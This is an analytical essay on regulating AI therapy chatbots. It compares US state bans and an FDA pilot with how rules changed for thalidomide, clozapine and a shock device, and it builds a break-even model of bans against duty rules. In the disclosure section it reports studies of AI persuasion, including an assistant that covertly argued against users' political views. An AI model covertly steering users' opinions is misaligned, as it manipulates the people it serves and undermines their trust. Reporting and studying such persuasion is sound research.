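*4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot* (Becker's Behavioral Health) reports that four companies had joined the FDA's pilot by August 21, 2026. One, SonderMind, is developing an app for adults with moderate depression or anxiety to use alongside therapy or medication. Another, Limbic, makes clinical reasoning software that outscored human therapists in the company's own study. *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* (Fierce Healthcare) describes Limbic's product Unpacked as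 a voice agent that phones Medicare patients for scheduled 20-minute sessions of cognitive behavioral therapy, under clinicians' oversight.

This is close to the supervised first step that the 2025 committee recommended. The FDA says it has not yet evaluated whether the pilot's devices work for these uses, and the data may not show whether they do. The agency asks for performance goals and a statistical plan, but its published instructions do not require a comparison group. Without one, lower scores among Limbic's patients would not prove that the calls helped.

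State bans could also limit the pilot. Rhode Island, Vermont and Maine exempt federally authorized tools, but an FDA decision not to enforce a rule is not an authorization, so these exemptions probably do not cover Unpacked. Rhode Island might still allow it because a clinician oversees the treatment and the patient can consent. In Illinois, a psychologist who let Unpacked conduct therapy sessions with a client would break the law.

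## Thalidomide, clozapine and the electric shock device: earlier bans that changed

Regulators kept the drugs thalidomide and clozapine from patients for years, then allowed them under strict conditions. The United States has since lifted the main conditions on clozapine. By contrast, an electric shock device was legal for decades before the FDA tried to ban it for one purpose.

### Thalidomide's return

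The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. Roughly 10,000 children worldwide were born with severe injuries, most visibly short or missing limbs, before companies began withdrawing the drug in late 1961.

The United States had never authorized thalidomide, so it did not need to ban it. Frances Kelsey of the FDA received the application in 1960 and kept asking for better evidence of safety, at first because of reports of nerve damage. The American licensee still gave tablets to more than 1,000 doctors to try on patients, and the FDA later counted 17 affected births.

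A drug in that position stays off the market until someone presents enough evidence to support a use. In the 1960s Jacob Sheskin, a doctor in Jerusalem, gave thalidomide to leprosy patients who could not sleep and found that it quickly relieved a painful skin inflammation. By the mid-1990s people with AIDS wanted it for mouth ulcers and severe weight loss, and American buyers' clubs were importing it with no safeguards against pregnancy, so withholding authorization no longer kept the drug from patients. Randy Warren, who was born with thalidomide injuries and led the Canadian victims' association, reluctantly preferred regulated sales to these unregulated imports.

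In July 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide for the leprosy complication. It required Celgene, the maker, to run a restricted distribution program that assigned duties to everyone who handled the drug.

| Who | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Celgene | Keep the register, train prescribers and pharmacists, survey patients, follow up pregnancies |
| Prescriber | Register, counsel each patient, order pregnancy tests |
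| Pharmacy | Register, check that the patient is enrolled, dispense at most four weeks' supply with no automatic refills |
| Women who could become pregnant | Take a test before starting, weekly for the first month and at least monthly afterward; use two methods of contraception |
| Men | Use condoms, because semen can contain the drug |

Limiting each prescription to a short supply largely enforced the testing requirement, because a patient who stopped coming for tests would run out of tablets within a month, without anyone having to track her down.

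In roughly its first six years, the program registered some 124,000 patients and confirmed only a handful of pregnancies. About 6,000 of the patients, or 5%, were women who could become pregnant, since most people taking thalidomide by then had cancer and were past childbearing age. The acne drug isotretinoin, which also causes birth defects, is a harder test because many of its users are young women. It has had a similar program since 2006, but a study of patients in California found nearly three pregnancies for every 1,000 courses of treatment, hardly fewer than under the looser program before it. Registration and testing therefore do not guarantee as few pregnancies as the thalidomide program had.

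Restricted distribution can also protect the company that runs it from competition. Mylan, a maker of generic drugs, sued Celgene in 2014 for refusing to sell it the thalidomide samples it needed to develop a copy. Celgene had cited the safety program as a reason. In 2019 Congress gave generic makers a way to sue for samples.

Since 2007 the FDA has had a general power to require such programs, which it calls risk evaluation and mitigation strategies (REMS). Two requirements mattered for clozapine: the company must periodically assess whether its program works, and the FDA must avoid restrictions that unduly burden patients' access.

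### Clozapine and the blood test

The Swiss company Sandoz introduced the antipsychotic clozapine in Europe in the early 1970s. In 1975 doctors in Finland reported that some patients had developed agranulocytosis, a near-total loss of the white blood cells that fight bacterial infection. At least eight died. Sandoz withdrew the drug in several countries and halted its plans for the United States, but psychiatrists elsewhere kept using it for patients nothing else had helped.

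A trial by Kane and colleagues, published in 1988, supported those psychiatrists. They studied 268 people with schizophrenia who had not responded to earlier drugs. Within six weeks, 30% of those on clozapine improved, compared with 4% of those on an older antipsychotic. The FDA approved clozapine in 1989 for patients like these, on condition that each had a blood test every week. Under a rule that clinicians called "no blood, no drug," a pharmacy could not dispense the next week's tablets without an acceptable result.

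The test works because the white cell count usually falls before an infection sets in. If the patient stops taking clozapine in time, the bone marrow normally recovers. Alvir and colleagues followed the first 11,555 American patients and reported in 1993 that 73 had developed agranulocytosis, 61 of them within three months of starting, and that two of the 73 had died. The risk of developing agranulocytosis in the first year was 0.8%.

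The best-known evidence that monitoring saved lives comes from Honigfeld and colleagues, who analyzed the manufacturer's registry of 99,502 patients in 1998. At the rates seen before the registry began, they would have expected 995 cases of agranulocytosis and 149 deaths over five years. The registry had 382 cases and 12 deaths. The share of cases that ended in death fell from 15% to about 3%, which is consistent with doctors catching the disorder early.

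Those figures probably overstate the effect of monitoring. The expected numbers came from a much smaller group of earlier patients, and doctors had become better at treating the infections. No trial randomly assigned patients to go without blood tests. Still, a twelvefold difference in deaths would be hard to explain if monitoring had no effect.

Monitoring also kept people from the drug. Sandoz at first sold clozapine only with its own testing service, at about $9,000 a year, and ended that requirement in 1991 after antitrust suits. The required tests were later reduced to weekly for six months, then every two weeks for six months, then monthly. On that schedule, a patient would have about 147 tests in ten years, 108 of them after the first year, when agranulocytosis is rare. Perhaps one in twenty Americans with schizophrenia takes clozapine, although a quarter or more do not respond well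 to other drugs. Blood tests are only part of the reason, since clozapine has other serious side effects and many psychiatrists have little experience with it. But going without clozapine is dangerous too, because it reduces suicidal behavior in people with schizophrenia, a use the FDA approved in 2002.

By 2018 the risk was much better understood. Myles and colleagues pooled studies covering about 450,000 people and estimated that the blood disorder killed 0.013% of patients, or around one in 7,700. By then the FDA had lowered the count at which treatment had to stop and made it easier to treat people whose counts are naturally low. When a new version of the REMS came out in 2021, clinicians and pharmacies had trouble enrolling and patients risked missing doses, so the FDA suspended enforcement of some requirements.

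In November 2024 the FDA's outside advisers voted 14 to 1 that the program was no longer needed to keep clozapine safe. In February 2025 the agency stopped expecting anyone to take part, and that June it formally ended the program. It concluded that the drug's benefits outweighed its risks without the program, and that ending it would make clozapine easier to get.

Clozapine's label still carries a warning and recommends that doctors order blood tests on a schedule, but a pharmacist can now dispense the drug without seeing a result. A doctor who never tests a new patient could still face a malpractice suit. In Kaplow's terms, the FDA replaced a rule with something closer to a standard. It will take several years of figures to tell whether more patients die of agranulocytosis as a result.

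### The ban on one use of a shock device

The FDA can ban a device that is already on the market, but it almost never does. It must find that the device substantially deceives people or presents "an unreasonable and substantial risk of illness or injury," and that a change in labeling would not fix the problem. FDA's *Medical Device Bans* explains that the agency does not need proof that anyone has been hurt. The only two bans in effect cover artificial hair fibers for implanting in the scalp (1983) and powdered medical gloves (2017).

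The FDA's attempt at a third ban is the closest precedent for a law that forbids a use of a technology but not the technology itself. *Judge Rotenberg Educational Center v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (Li, Siddiqui and Gibbs, 2022) describes it as the first time the agency used its power to ban devices against a particular use.

The Judge Rotenberg Educational Center, in Massachusetts, treats people with severe mental disabilities, some of whom bang their heads or bite themselves badly enough to cause brain injuries or blindness. It makes a device that shocks the wearer's skin when they do this. No other facility in the country uses shocks for this purpose, and a ban would affect only about 50 people, according to ACL, the federal agency that supports older and disabled people. Similar devices help some smokers quit.

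Massachusetts already imposed heavy duties on the Center. Several clinicians had to certify that other treatments had failed or that nothing ruled out the shocks. A peer review committee and a human rights committee had to agree, and then a judge had to approve the treatment for each patient. Few of the duties states now place on chatbot operators are nearly as strict.

The FDA nevertheless announced a ban in *Banned Devices; Electrical Stimulation Devices for Self-Injurious or Aggressive Behavior* (2020). It found that the shocks can cause burns, panic and post-traumatic stress. They sometimes stop the behavior at once, but the agency saw no good evidence of a lasting effect and judged other treatments safer and generally successful. The Massachusetts procedure determined which patients received shocks, but it could not make up for weak evidence that the shocks worked.

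The FDA did not ban the device's use by smokers because the risks were different. A smoker usually controls the device, can switch it off and can tell a doctor about any harm. At the Center, someone else controls the device or it triggers automatically, and some patients cannot explain what it is doing to them.

### Why the court struck the ban down

The Center and some of its patients' families challenged the ban and won by two votes to one. In *Judge Rotenberg Educational Center, Inc. v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2021), the D.C. Circuit based its decision on two statutes, one that let the FDA make a device "a banned device" and another that forbade the agency to interfere with a practitioner's authority to prescribe "any legally marketed device" for any condition. The court did not decide whether the shocks were safe or effective.

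Judge David Sentelle, writing for the majority, reasoned that the shock device was legally marketed because it was still legal for smokers. Practitioners could therefore use it for any condition they chose, just as doctors often prescribe approved products for unapproved purposes, and a ban on one use took that choice away.

The FDA replied that if it could ban the device, it must be able to impose a milder restriction. Sentelle rejected this because a government may have a broad power and still lack a narrower one, if using the narrower one breaks another rule. He also reasoned that choosing treatments is part of medical practice, which the states traditionally regulate.

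Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan dissented. He asked why Congress would force the FDA either to ban a device's valuable use along with its dangerous one or to allow both. The agency already regulated devices by their purpose. It puts devices that send a current through the head in Class II if they are for insomnia or anxiety, but in Class III if they are for depression. Srinivasan thought a device could likewise be legally marketed for one purpose and not another. His argument is much better as policy, though the majority's reading of the statute was plausible.

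The court refused to rehear the case in late November 2021, as Disability Scoop's *Court Won’t Reconsider FDA Ban On Shock Devices For Those With Disabilities* (2021) reports. Congress then sided with Srinivasan. Since December 29, 2022, the U.S. Code has allowed the FDA to ban a device for one or more intended uses. A device banned for a use no longer counts as legally marketed for it, so practitioners are no longer free to prescribe it for that use.

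The FDA proposed the same ban again in *Banned Devices; Proposal To Ban Electrical Stimulation Devices* (2024). The ban would cover devices that patients already wear, but researchers could still study the devices with permission. The FDA found five new studies since its earlier review. Staff of the Center wrote or co-wrote four of them, apparently using much the same patient data it had already submitted, so they did little to change the agency's mind. The FDA estimated that the ban would cost about $4.6 million a year, mainly because some patients might move to other facilities.

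In May 2026, Disability Scoop's *FDA May Finalize Ban On Shock Devices* reported that the agency expected to finish the rule that month, but it did not. Filter's *White House Releases Long-Overdue Federal Rulemaking Agenda* gives November 2026 as the new target and notes that the Center was still using the devices. The FDA does not appear to have issued a final rule since then, more than twelve years after it first put the question to an expert panel.

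The 2021 ruling does not stop Illinois from forbidding one use of a chatbot, such as therapy, because it enforced a limit that Congress had placed on a federal agency. If anything, Sentelle's view that treatment decisions belong to the states helps Illinois. The FDA could now try to ban therapy as an intended use of AI, but only for products that are devices. That probably leaves out ChatGPT, whereas the intended use of the Center's shocks was hard to deny.

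### What made change possible

The clozapine rules changed because regulators could count the harm. A cheap blood test can detect agranulocytosis, often before the patient feels ill, and the disorder is rare enough in people not taking clozapine that doctors could usually attribute it to the drug. From those counts, the FDA could see that most of the danger came in the first months of treatment, and could weigh it against the harm of leaving people untreated. Pregnancies in patients taking thalidomide are similarly easy to detect.

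The counts existed because Celgene and Sandoz could sell their drugs only if they kept registers. Pharmacies had a strong reason to supply the data, since a patient without a test result got no tablets. The Center also had plenty of data, but it was the only maker and user of its device, and its own staff wrote up most of the results. Regulators therefore learned less from decades of use of the device than from five years of clozapine use.

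The Illinois and Nevada bans assign no one a comparable task. A company that obeys them has no patients in those states to report on, and neither law requires an agency to review the evidence on a schedule. The Vermont and Rhode Island exemptions for federally authorized products are closer to the thalidomide model, because a company can reach patients by producing evidence. But producing evidence is not enough by itself. Evidence showed by 1993 that clozapine's risk was concentrated early in treatment, yet monthly tests for long-term patients remained compulsory until 2025.

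### Where the comparison with AI fails

Clozapine was the same molecule in 2025 as in 1975, so every year of use added to what doctors knew about it, and the FDA could rely on old data when it ended the program. An AI company may replace its model within months. ChatGPT has so many users that it could match the whole clozapine registry in an hour, which helps detect harms that appear quickly. But dependence on a chatbot might take a year to develop, and by then the model that caused it may be gone. Device law partly allows for change by letting the FDA approve planned updates in advance. But under the U.S. Code, a competitor seeking clearance may compare its product only with the version before those updates.

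The pharmacist's role is harder to reproduce for a chatbot. A pharmacist works for neither the drug company nor the patient, holds a license that can be revoked, and can refuse to hand over the tablets. With a chatbot, only the operator can refuse access, and it earns money when the conversation continues. For a prescribed therapy app, a clinician could fill this role by renewing the patient's access each month after a short check. That would not work for a general-purpose chatbot, which anyone can open without a prescription. A user turned away by one company could switch to another or run a freely available model on a home computer, without having to smuggle in a physical product as thalidomide buyers' clubs did.

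Operators have one advantage over pharmacists because they can examine every message, while a pharmacist may see a patient once a month and learn little about the days between. But a suicide detector's output is much less reliable than a white cell count.

Even a complete count of deaths among a chatbot's users would be hard to interpret. When a patient on clozapine loses nearly all their infection-fighting cells, doctors naturally suspect the drug. But depressed people died by suicide before chatbots existed, so a thousand deaths could mean that the chatbot was harming people or that it attracted people who were already in danger. A registry of users alone could not show which, because researchers would need to compare them with similar people who did not use the chatbot.

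## How bans and duties fare as AI systems improve

Regulators took decades to revise clozapine's rules to match the evidence. Rules for AI will have to change faster, and the table compares how each of them could do so.

| Rule | Trigger | Who must act | Evidence that could lift or tighten it | Review date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois and Nevada bans | Offering AI as therapy | Companies and clinicians | None named; change needs a new law | None |
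| Vermont, Rhode Island and Maine bans | Offering AI as therapy | Companies and clinicians | Federal authorization lifts the ban for that product | One report in Vermont, due January 2027 |
| California SB 903 (vetoed) | AI psychotherapy without a professional's approval | Companies and clinicians | FDA authorization would have lifted part of it | None apparent |
| Tennessee and California title rules | Presenting AI as a licensed professional | Companies | None, because performance is irrelevant | None apparent |
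| Utah HB 452 | AI that people would reasonably take for therapy | Supplier | The supplier's own tests, which count only toward its defense | None apparent |
| New York, California and Oregon companion laws | Start or length of a chat; suicidal thoughts | Operator | Referral counts in California and Oregon could inform a new law | None apparent |
| California AB 1064 (vetoed) and Connecticut | Foreseeable capability to harm a minor | Company | Tests showing that the harm is no longer foreseeable | None apparent |
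| EU prohibited practices | A listed practice, often with likely harm | Companies that supply or use the AI | Any, but change needs a new law | Every year |
| FDA device rules | A claim to treat a disease | Maker | Trials before sale, monitoring afterward | At each significant change |
| Thalidomide and clozapine programs | Each prescription | Maker, doctor, pharmacist and patient | Counts of pregnancies, blood disorders and deaths | Periodic, under the 2007 law |
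| Proposed ban on shock devices | Use against self-injury or aggression | Maker and clinicians | Good evidence of a lasting benefit | None apparent |

A company with excellent trial results could use them to win FDA authorization, which would let it reach patients in Vermont, Rhode Island or Maine. Illinois offers no such route, so the company could only present the results to legislators. Bad results have just as little effect under a rule that restricts only the titles a chatbot may use, as long as the chatbot is labeled honestly. The EU must review its list of prohibited practices every year, but it doesn't have to change the list.

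### A break-even model

A simple model shows when a ban does better than a duty rule. Take 100,000 people who would use a therapy chatbot if it were legal. Let *n* be the share who have no other care, and *B* the benefit to each of them. The model assumes that people who could see a therapist gain nothing extra. Let *h* be the chance that a chatbot without safeguards seriously harms a user, *H* the size of that harm, and *m* the share of such harms that the required safeguards miss. For each would-be user, the net outcome is:

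duty rule = *nB* − *mhH*

Under a ban, most of these people go without a chatbot, which counts as zero. But a share *e* evades the ban by turning to unregulated chatbots. Suppose these help as much as the banned product but have no safeguards:

ban = *e*(*nB* − *hH*)

PHTI's *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026) also argues that evaluators should compare autonomous AI with the care patients get today, not with ideal care. For many people who would use a therapy chatbot, that baseline is no care.

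In an invented example, 40% of would-be users have no other care, and one serious harm offsets the benefit to 100 people (*B* = 1, *H* = 100). The chance of harm without safeguards is 2%, safeguards fail to prevent 40% of harms, and 20% of people evade the ban. The duty rule then yields 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 per person, or −40,000 in total. The ban yields 0.2 × (0.4 − 2) = −0.32 per person, or −32,000 in total, which is still bad but less so. If better AI halves the chance of harm to 1%, the duty rule's total rises to zero and the ban's only to −12,000, so the duty rule becomes the better option.

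Setting the two formulas equal gives the largest share of harms that safeguards can miss before the ban does better:

*m\** = *e* + (1 − *e*)*nB* / (*hH*)

| Chance of harm without safeguards | Nobody evades the ban | 20% evade | 40% evade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | 36% | 52% |
| 1% | 40% | 52% | 64% |
| 0.5% | 80% | 84% | 88% |
| 0.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

As AI becomes safer, the duty rule can leave less harm than the ban even with worse safeguards. When the risk is 0.4%, the duty rule does at least as well as the ban with no safeguards. Evasion matters most when chatbots are dangerous. The break-even share of harms missed by the safeguards never falls below *e*, the share of people who evade the ban. If the safeguards miss a smaller share than *e*, the duty rule leaves less harm than the ban however high the risk is.

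That result depends on the unregulated chatbots having no safeguards, which is too pessimistic about today's leading products. Nepal and colleagues found that all 17 chatbots they tested referred users who spoke openly of suicide. If the unregulated chatbots miss the same share of harms as the regulated ones, the ban's outcome becomes *e*(*nB* − *mhH*), a fraction *e* of the duty rule's. The ban is then better only if the duty rule does more harm than good, regardless of how many people evade the ban. Nobody seems to have measured how many people evade the existing bans.

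The harm rate is just as uncertain. The trial by Kuta and colleagues could not rule out a rate of nearly 3%, which is higher than any in the table. The weight given to a serious harm is a moral judgment, and raising it from 100 to 1,000 would divide every harm rate in the table by ten. There is also little evidence on the benefit to people without other care. Aldhalimi reports that 93% of the young people who had asked AI for mental health advice found it helpful, but people can find advice helpful even when it does not improve their mental health.

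Better AI could also strengthen the case for a ban. If an improved chatbot attracts people who would otherwise have seen a therapist, the share of users with no other care falls. If that share halves from 40% to 20%, with a harm rate of 1% and 20% evasion, the break-even point drops from 52% to 36%. But the model is biased against AI here, because a chatbot that surpassed therapists would also benefit the people who switched.

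### Reasons for a ban that lapse

People who support bans because they worry about errors are making a claim about the harm rate. Their best argument is that a flaw in a popular model can affect everyone who triggers it, which could be many more people than the few hundred patients a bad therapist can fail. Some of the resulting harm, such as suicide, is irreversible.

One argument against bans is that AI makes fewer errors as it improves, and in parts of medicine it may already make fewer than people do. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists studies in which language models outperformed physicians at gathering information, diagnosing and recommending treatment, including one that used simulated exams. eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports that some health care experts now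 argue AI could deliver better care than doctors alone or doctors using AI. If that became true of therapy, requiring a licensed human to approve every decision would add errors. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, replied that medicine is more than a collection of tasks. He may be right, but that would be a different reason for a ban than AI's errors.

A second worry is that nobody has tested these products properly. Patients cannot easily tell a good AI therapist from a bad one, so it is reasonable to require sellers to prove that their products are good before offering them. This justifies mandatory testing but not a permanent ban. The worry no longer applies to a product once the evidence is in, but it can return with the next version. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Agentic AI may take humans out of the loop* (2026) warns that a self-updating system cleared today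 may behave materially differently within months. So even if rapid progress makes errors less of a concern, it also produces new versions that have not been tested.

### Reasons that remain

Accountability would matter even if AI made no more mistakes than a good therapist. A therapist who harms a patient can lose their license and income. A chatbot can't be penalized this way, and its maker may be unable to compensate the patient.

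A legislature can make the company responsible for its AI. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted draft legislation on November 24, 2026, that would treat a company offering clinical AI as a provider and leave it open to malpractice claims, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). Requiring a licensed human doesn't guarantee much by itself. In California, as Nonalgorithmic points out, a clinician may still have to resist a system that the hospital has bought and encourages everyone to use. As AI improves, reviewers will find fewer errors and may look less carefully for them, which would leave the clinician formally accountable without making the patient much safer.

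Some people believe that patients have a right to human care. In their view, someone in despair deserves the attention of a person who can understand suffering, and a chatbot cannot give that attention even if its patients recover just as fast. Most participants in the study by Wang and colleagues said they would prefer a human therapist.

But banning AI therapy does not provide patients with human therapists. To protect this right, a state would pay for more clinicians, or forbid insurers and clinics to replace a human with AI against the patient's wishes. Either would protect people who want a human without taking the chatbot from people who prefer it. A ban could, however, keep insurers funding human therapists, which they might stop doing once a cheaper substitute is legal. A right to refuse AI is of little use if no therapists are left.

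The best argument for protecting therapists' jobs is that patients also depend on there being enough therapists. Chatbots refer people in crisis to humans, and most proposals for clinical AI need clinicians to supervise it. If AI takes the routine cases, fewer people may train as therapists, and there may be too few when the AI fails. This argument gets stronger as AI improves, since better AI can replace more people. The counterargument is that a ban puts the burden on patients who go untreated. Public funding for training and crisis services would keep clinicians available at taxpayers' expense instead.

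In the model, if the chance of harm fell to zero, the duty rule would still beat the ban by (1 − *e*)*nB* per would-be user. With the numbers above, that equals the full benefit for 32,000 of the 100,000 would-be users. Someone who supports a ban for the sake of accountability, human care or jobs must think these are worth at least that much.

The AMA has used both kinds of argument. In its August 2026 framework, it insisted that doctors remain central to patient care (Owens, 2026, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*). In October, it said that AI must earn clinical authority through evidence (Bruce, 2026, *AMA*). These positions are compatible for now but would conflict if evidence came to support AI working without a doctor.

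### Whether duties age better

Duties may have an advantage over bans as AI improves, at least in detecting crises. Recognizing despair in a message is a language task, so a better language model should miss fewer crises. But how the chatbot then responds depends on how its maker trains it. In tests by Nepal and colleagues, newer versions were quicker to stop recommending help after users refused it.

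Disclosure duties are less certain to keep working as AI systems improve. A notice that a chatbot is AI corrects users who think they are talking to a person, but it may not make the chatbot any less persuasive.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured AI's power to persuade in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. On UK policy questions, AI shifted opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The researchers then had AI and professional fundraisers ask people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, while the fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence.

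AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. People were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with people's feeling that the other party had lied.

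The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to AI, so the experiments do not directly test the effect of disclosure. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite other research in which labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Five to ten months after the experiments, AI's influence on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months.

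Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran a longer test with 3,160 people who used an AI assistant in ordinary life. For some, the assistant argued against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, these arguments had moved support for a specific proposal by about 1 percentage point, and the true effect could easily be zero. A single openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points.

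The hidden effort failed partly because the assistant had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to influence never encountered the topic. The targeted group was also slightly more likely to think the assistant was biased, and less willing to keep using it.

The result of the open conversation is more worrying for disclosure. Participants had used the AI platform for months and presumably knew that they were talking to software. They also rated the conversation as far more likely than a neutral chat to be an attempt to persuade them, by 1.55 standard deviations. Even so, it changed many of their answers.

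Therapy resembles the open conversation more than the hidden campaign, because the woman who has felt worthless for weeks raises the subject herself, wants advice, and may talk about it for an hour. But both studies concern politics and charity, and people may resist bad advice about their own lives more firmly than arguments about policy. The studies suggest that disclosure never did much to reduce persuasion, and neither shows that it protected people better when AI was weaker. This weakness of disclosure will matter more if AI becomes more persuasive.

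The same persuasive ability could make referrals work better. A chatbot that raises more for charity than a professional fundraiser might also be good at persuading a suicidal person to call 988, although nobody appears to have tested this. A legislature that limited the length of replies to curb persuasion would make those referrals less persuasive too.

Velez and colleagues suggest auditing chatbots as an alternative to notices. Persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so auditors can send it the same prompts repeatedly and look for changes in its replies. They could check whether a therapy chatbot discourages users from seeing friends or canceling a subscription. Such audits examine the chatbot's conduct, so they could remain useful as models become more persuasive.

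### Rules that adjust

An expiry date is the simplest way to stop a ban from outlasting its reasons. If a ban lapsed after three years, its supporters would have to persuade the legislature to renew it. But an expiry date alone doesn't produce evidence, so legislators might know as little at renewal as they did at the start. They might also let a useful ban lapse through neglect. Replacing the ban with a set of duties when it expires would be safer.

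Utah's 12-month pilot of AI prescription renewals shows how hard it is to choose how long a pilot should last. Tanner (2026) reports in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* that a licensed practitioner was still authorizing every request ten months after the state announced the pilot. Unless the state extends it, the pilot may end before showing how the AI performs without review.

A competence test would tie the rule to performance instead of a date, but choosing the pass mark is difficult. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, asked whether an algorithm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, should need 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy, and said nobody knows. The break-even model suggests no single figure can be right everywhere. A chatbot too unreliable for a city with plenty of therapists might still improve on what people have in a county with none. A local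 pass mark would reflect that, but it would also allow less reliable AI in poorer places.

Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather (2026), in *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, argue that benchmarks should assess clinical reasoning and the safety of the process as well as the final output. A chatbot could recommend a hotline in every test because it had learned the test's phrasing, then miss a patient who expressed the same thought in different words.

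Licensing would add supervision after initial testing. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed in 2025 that regulators treat generative AI in health care like a human clinician, who needs a license and works under supervision. Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent–But Effects Fade* reports that Alon Bergman, Zeke Emanuel and Bob Wachter have endorsed the idea, especially for systems that plan and carry out tasks on their own. In an editorial, Rittenberg (2025) calls licensing more flexible than current regulation but notes that someone must still assess a model's potential for harm before deployment. Medical boards may lack the expertise, and liability for errors remains unsettled.

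The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, has written a model bill that would let states license companies to diagnose, treat and prescribe through AI without human supervision of each case. A company would start with a two-year provisional license and get a full one when its AI performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider," according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026).

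That is a sensible standard for a full license, but patients would use the AI for up to two years before it had to meet that standard. If the state did not decide on an application within 90 days, the company would get its provisional license automatically by swearing that it qualified. An understaffed agency could approve a product without examining it. Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions in 2026, and neither passed.

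Utah's draft instead sorts clinical AI by how much human review it gets. An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. A directive system may act first and be reviewed afterward if it follows a preapproved protocol. Integrated autonomous systems make diagnoses and treatment decisions without "meaningful review," which the draft defines as a licensed provider checking each output for the specific patient before the patient receives it. A state could move a product from one class to the next as evidence accumulated. The definition of review would also stop a company from calling its AI supervised just because a clinician skims a weekly summary.

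Joshua Sharfstein, a former FDA official, rejects the comparison between clinicians and AI agents that order tests or change prescriptions. In a September 2026 article, he set out six principles for overseeing these agents. According to Nonalgorithmic, he argues that such an agent is "a technology product sold for profit" and can affect more people in a day than any licensed clinician. He therefore wants independent checks of companies' promotional claims and careful attention to the conditions in which people use the product. A patient may come to trust an agent that adjusts blood pressure medication if the patient's own physician recommends it. Sharfstein contrasts this with offering the same technology widely to people who have no such relationship with a doctor.

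His approach fits rapid change better than a ban, because a regulator can widen the conditions of use without declaring that AI is as good as a therapist. It would suit Limbic's supervised phone sessions, for example. But if a chatbot may treat only patients whose clinician recommends it, people with no clinician get nothing, and they are the ones who benefit in the model. To reach them, a regulator would have to accept more risk or find another safeguard, such as a short call with a nurse before the first session.
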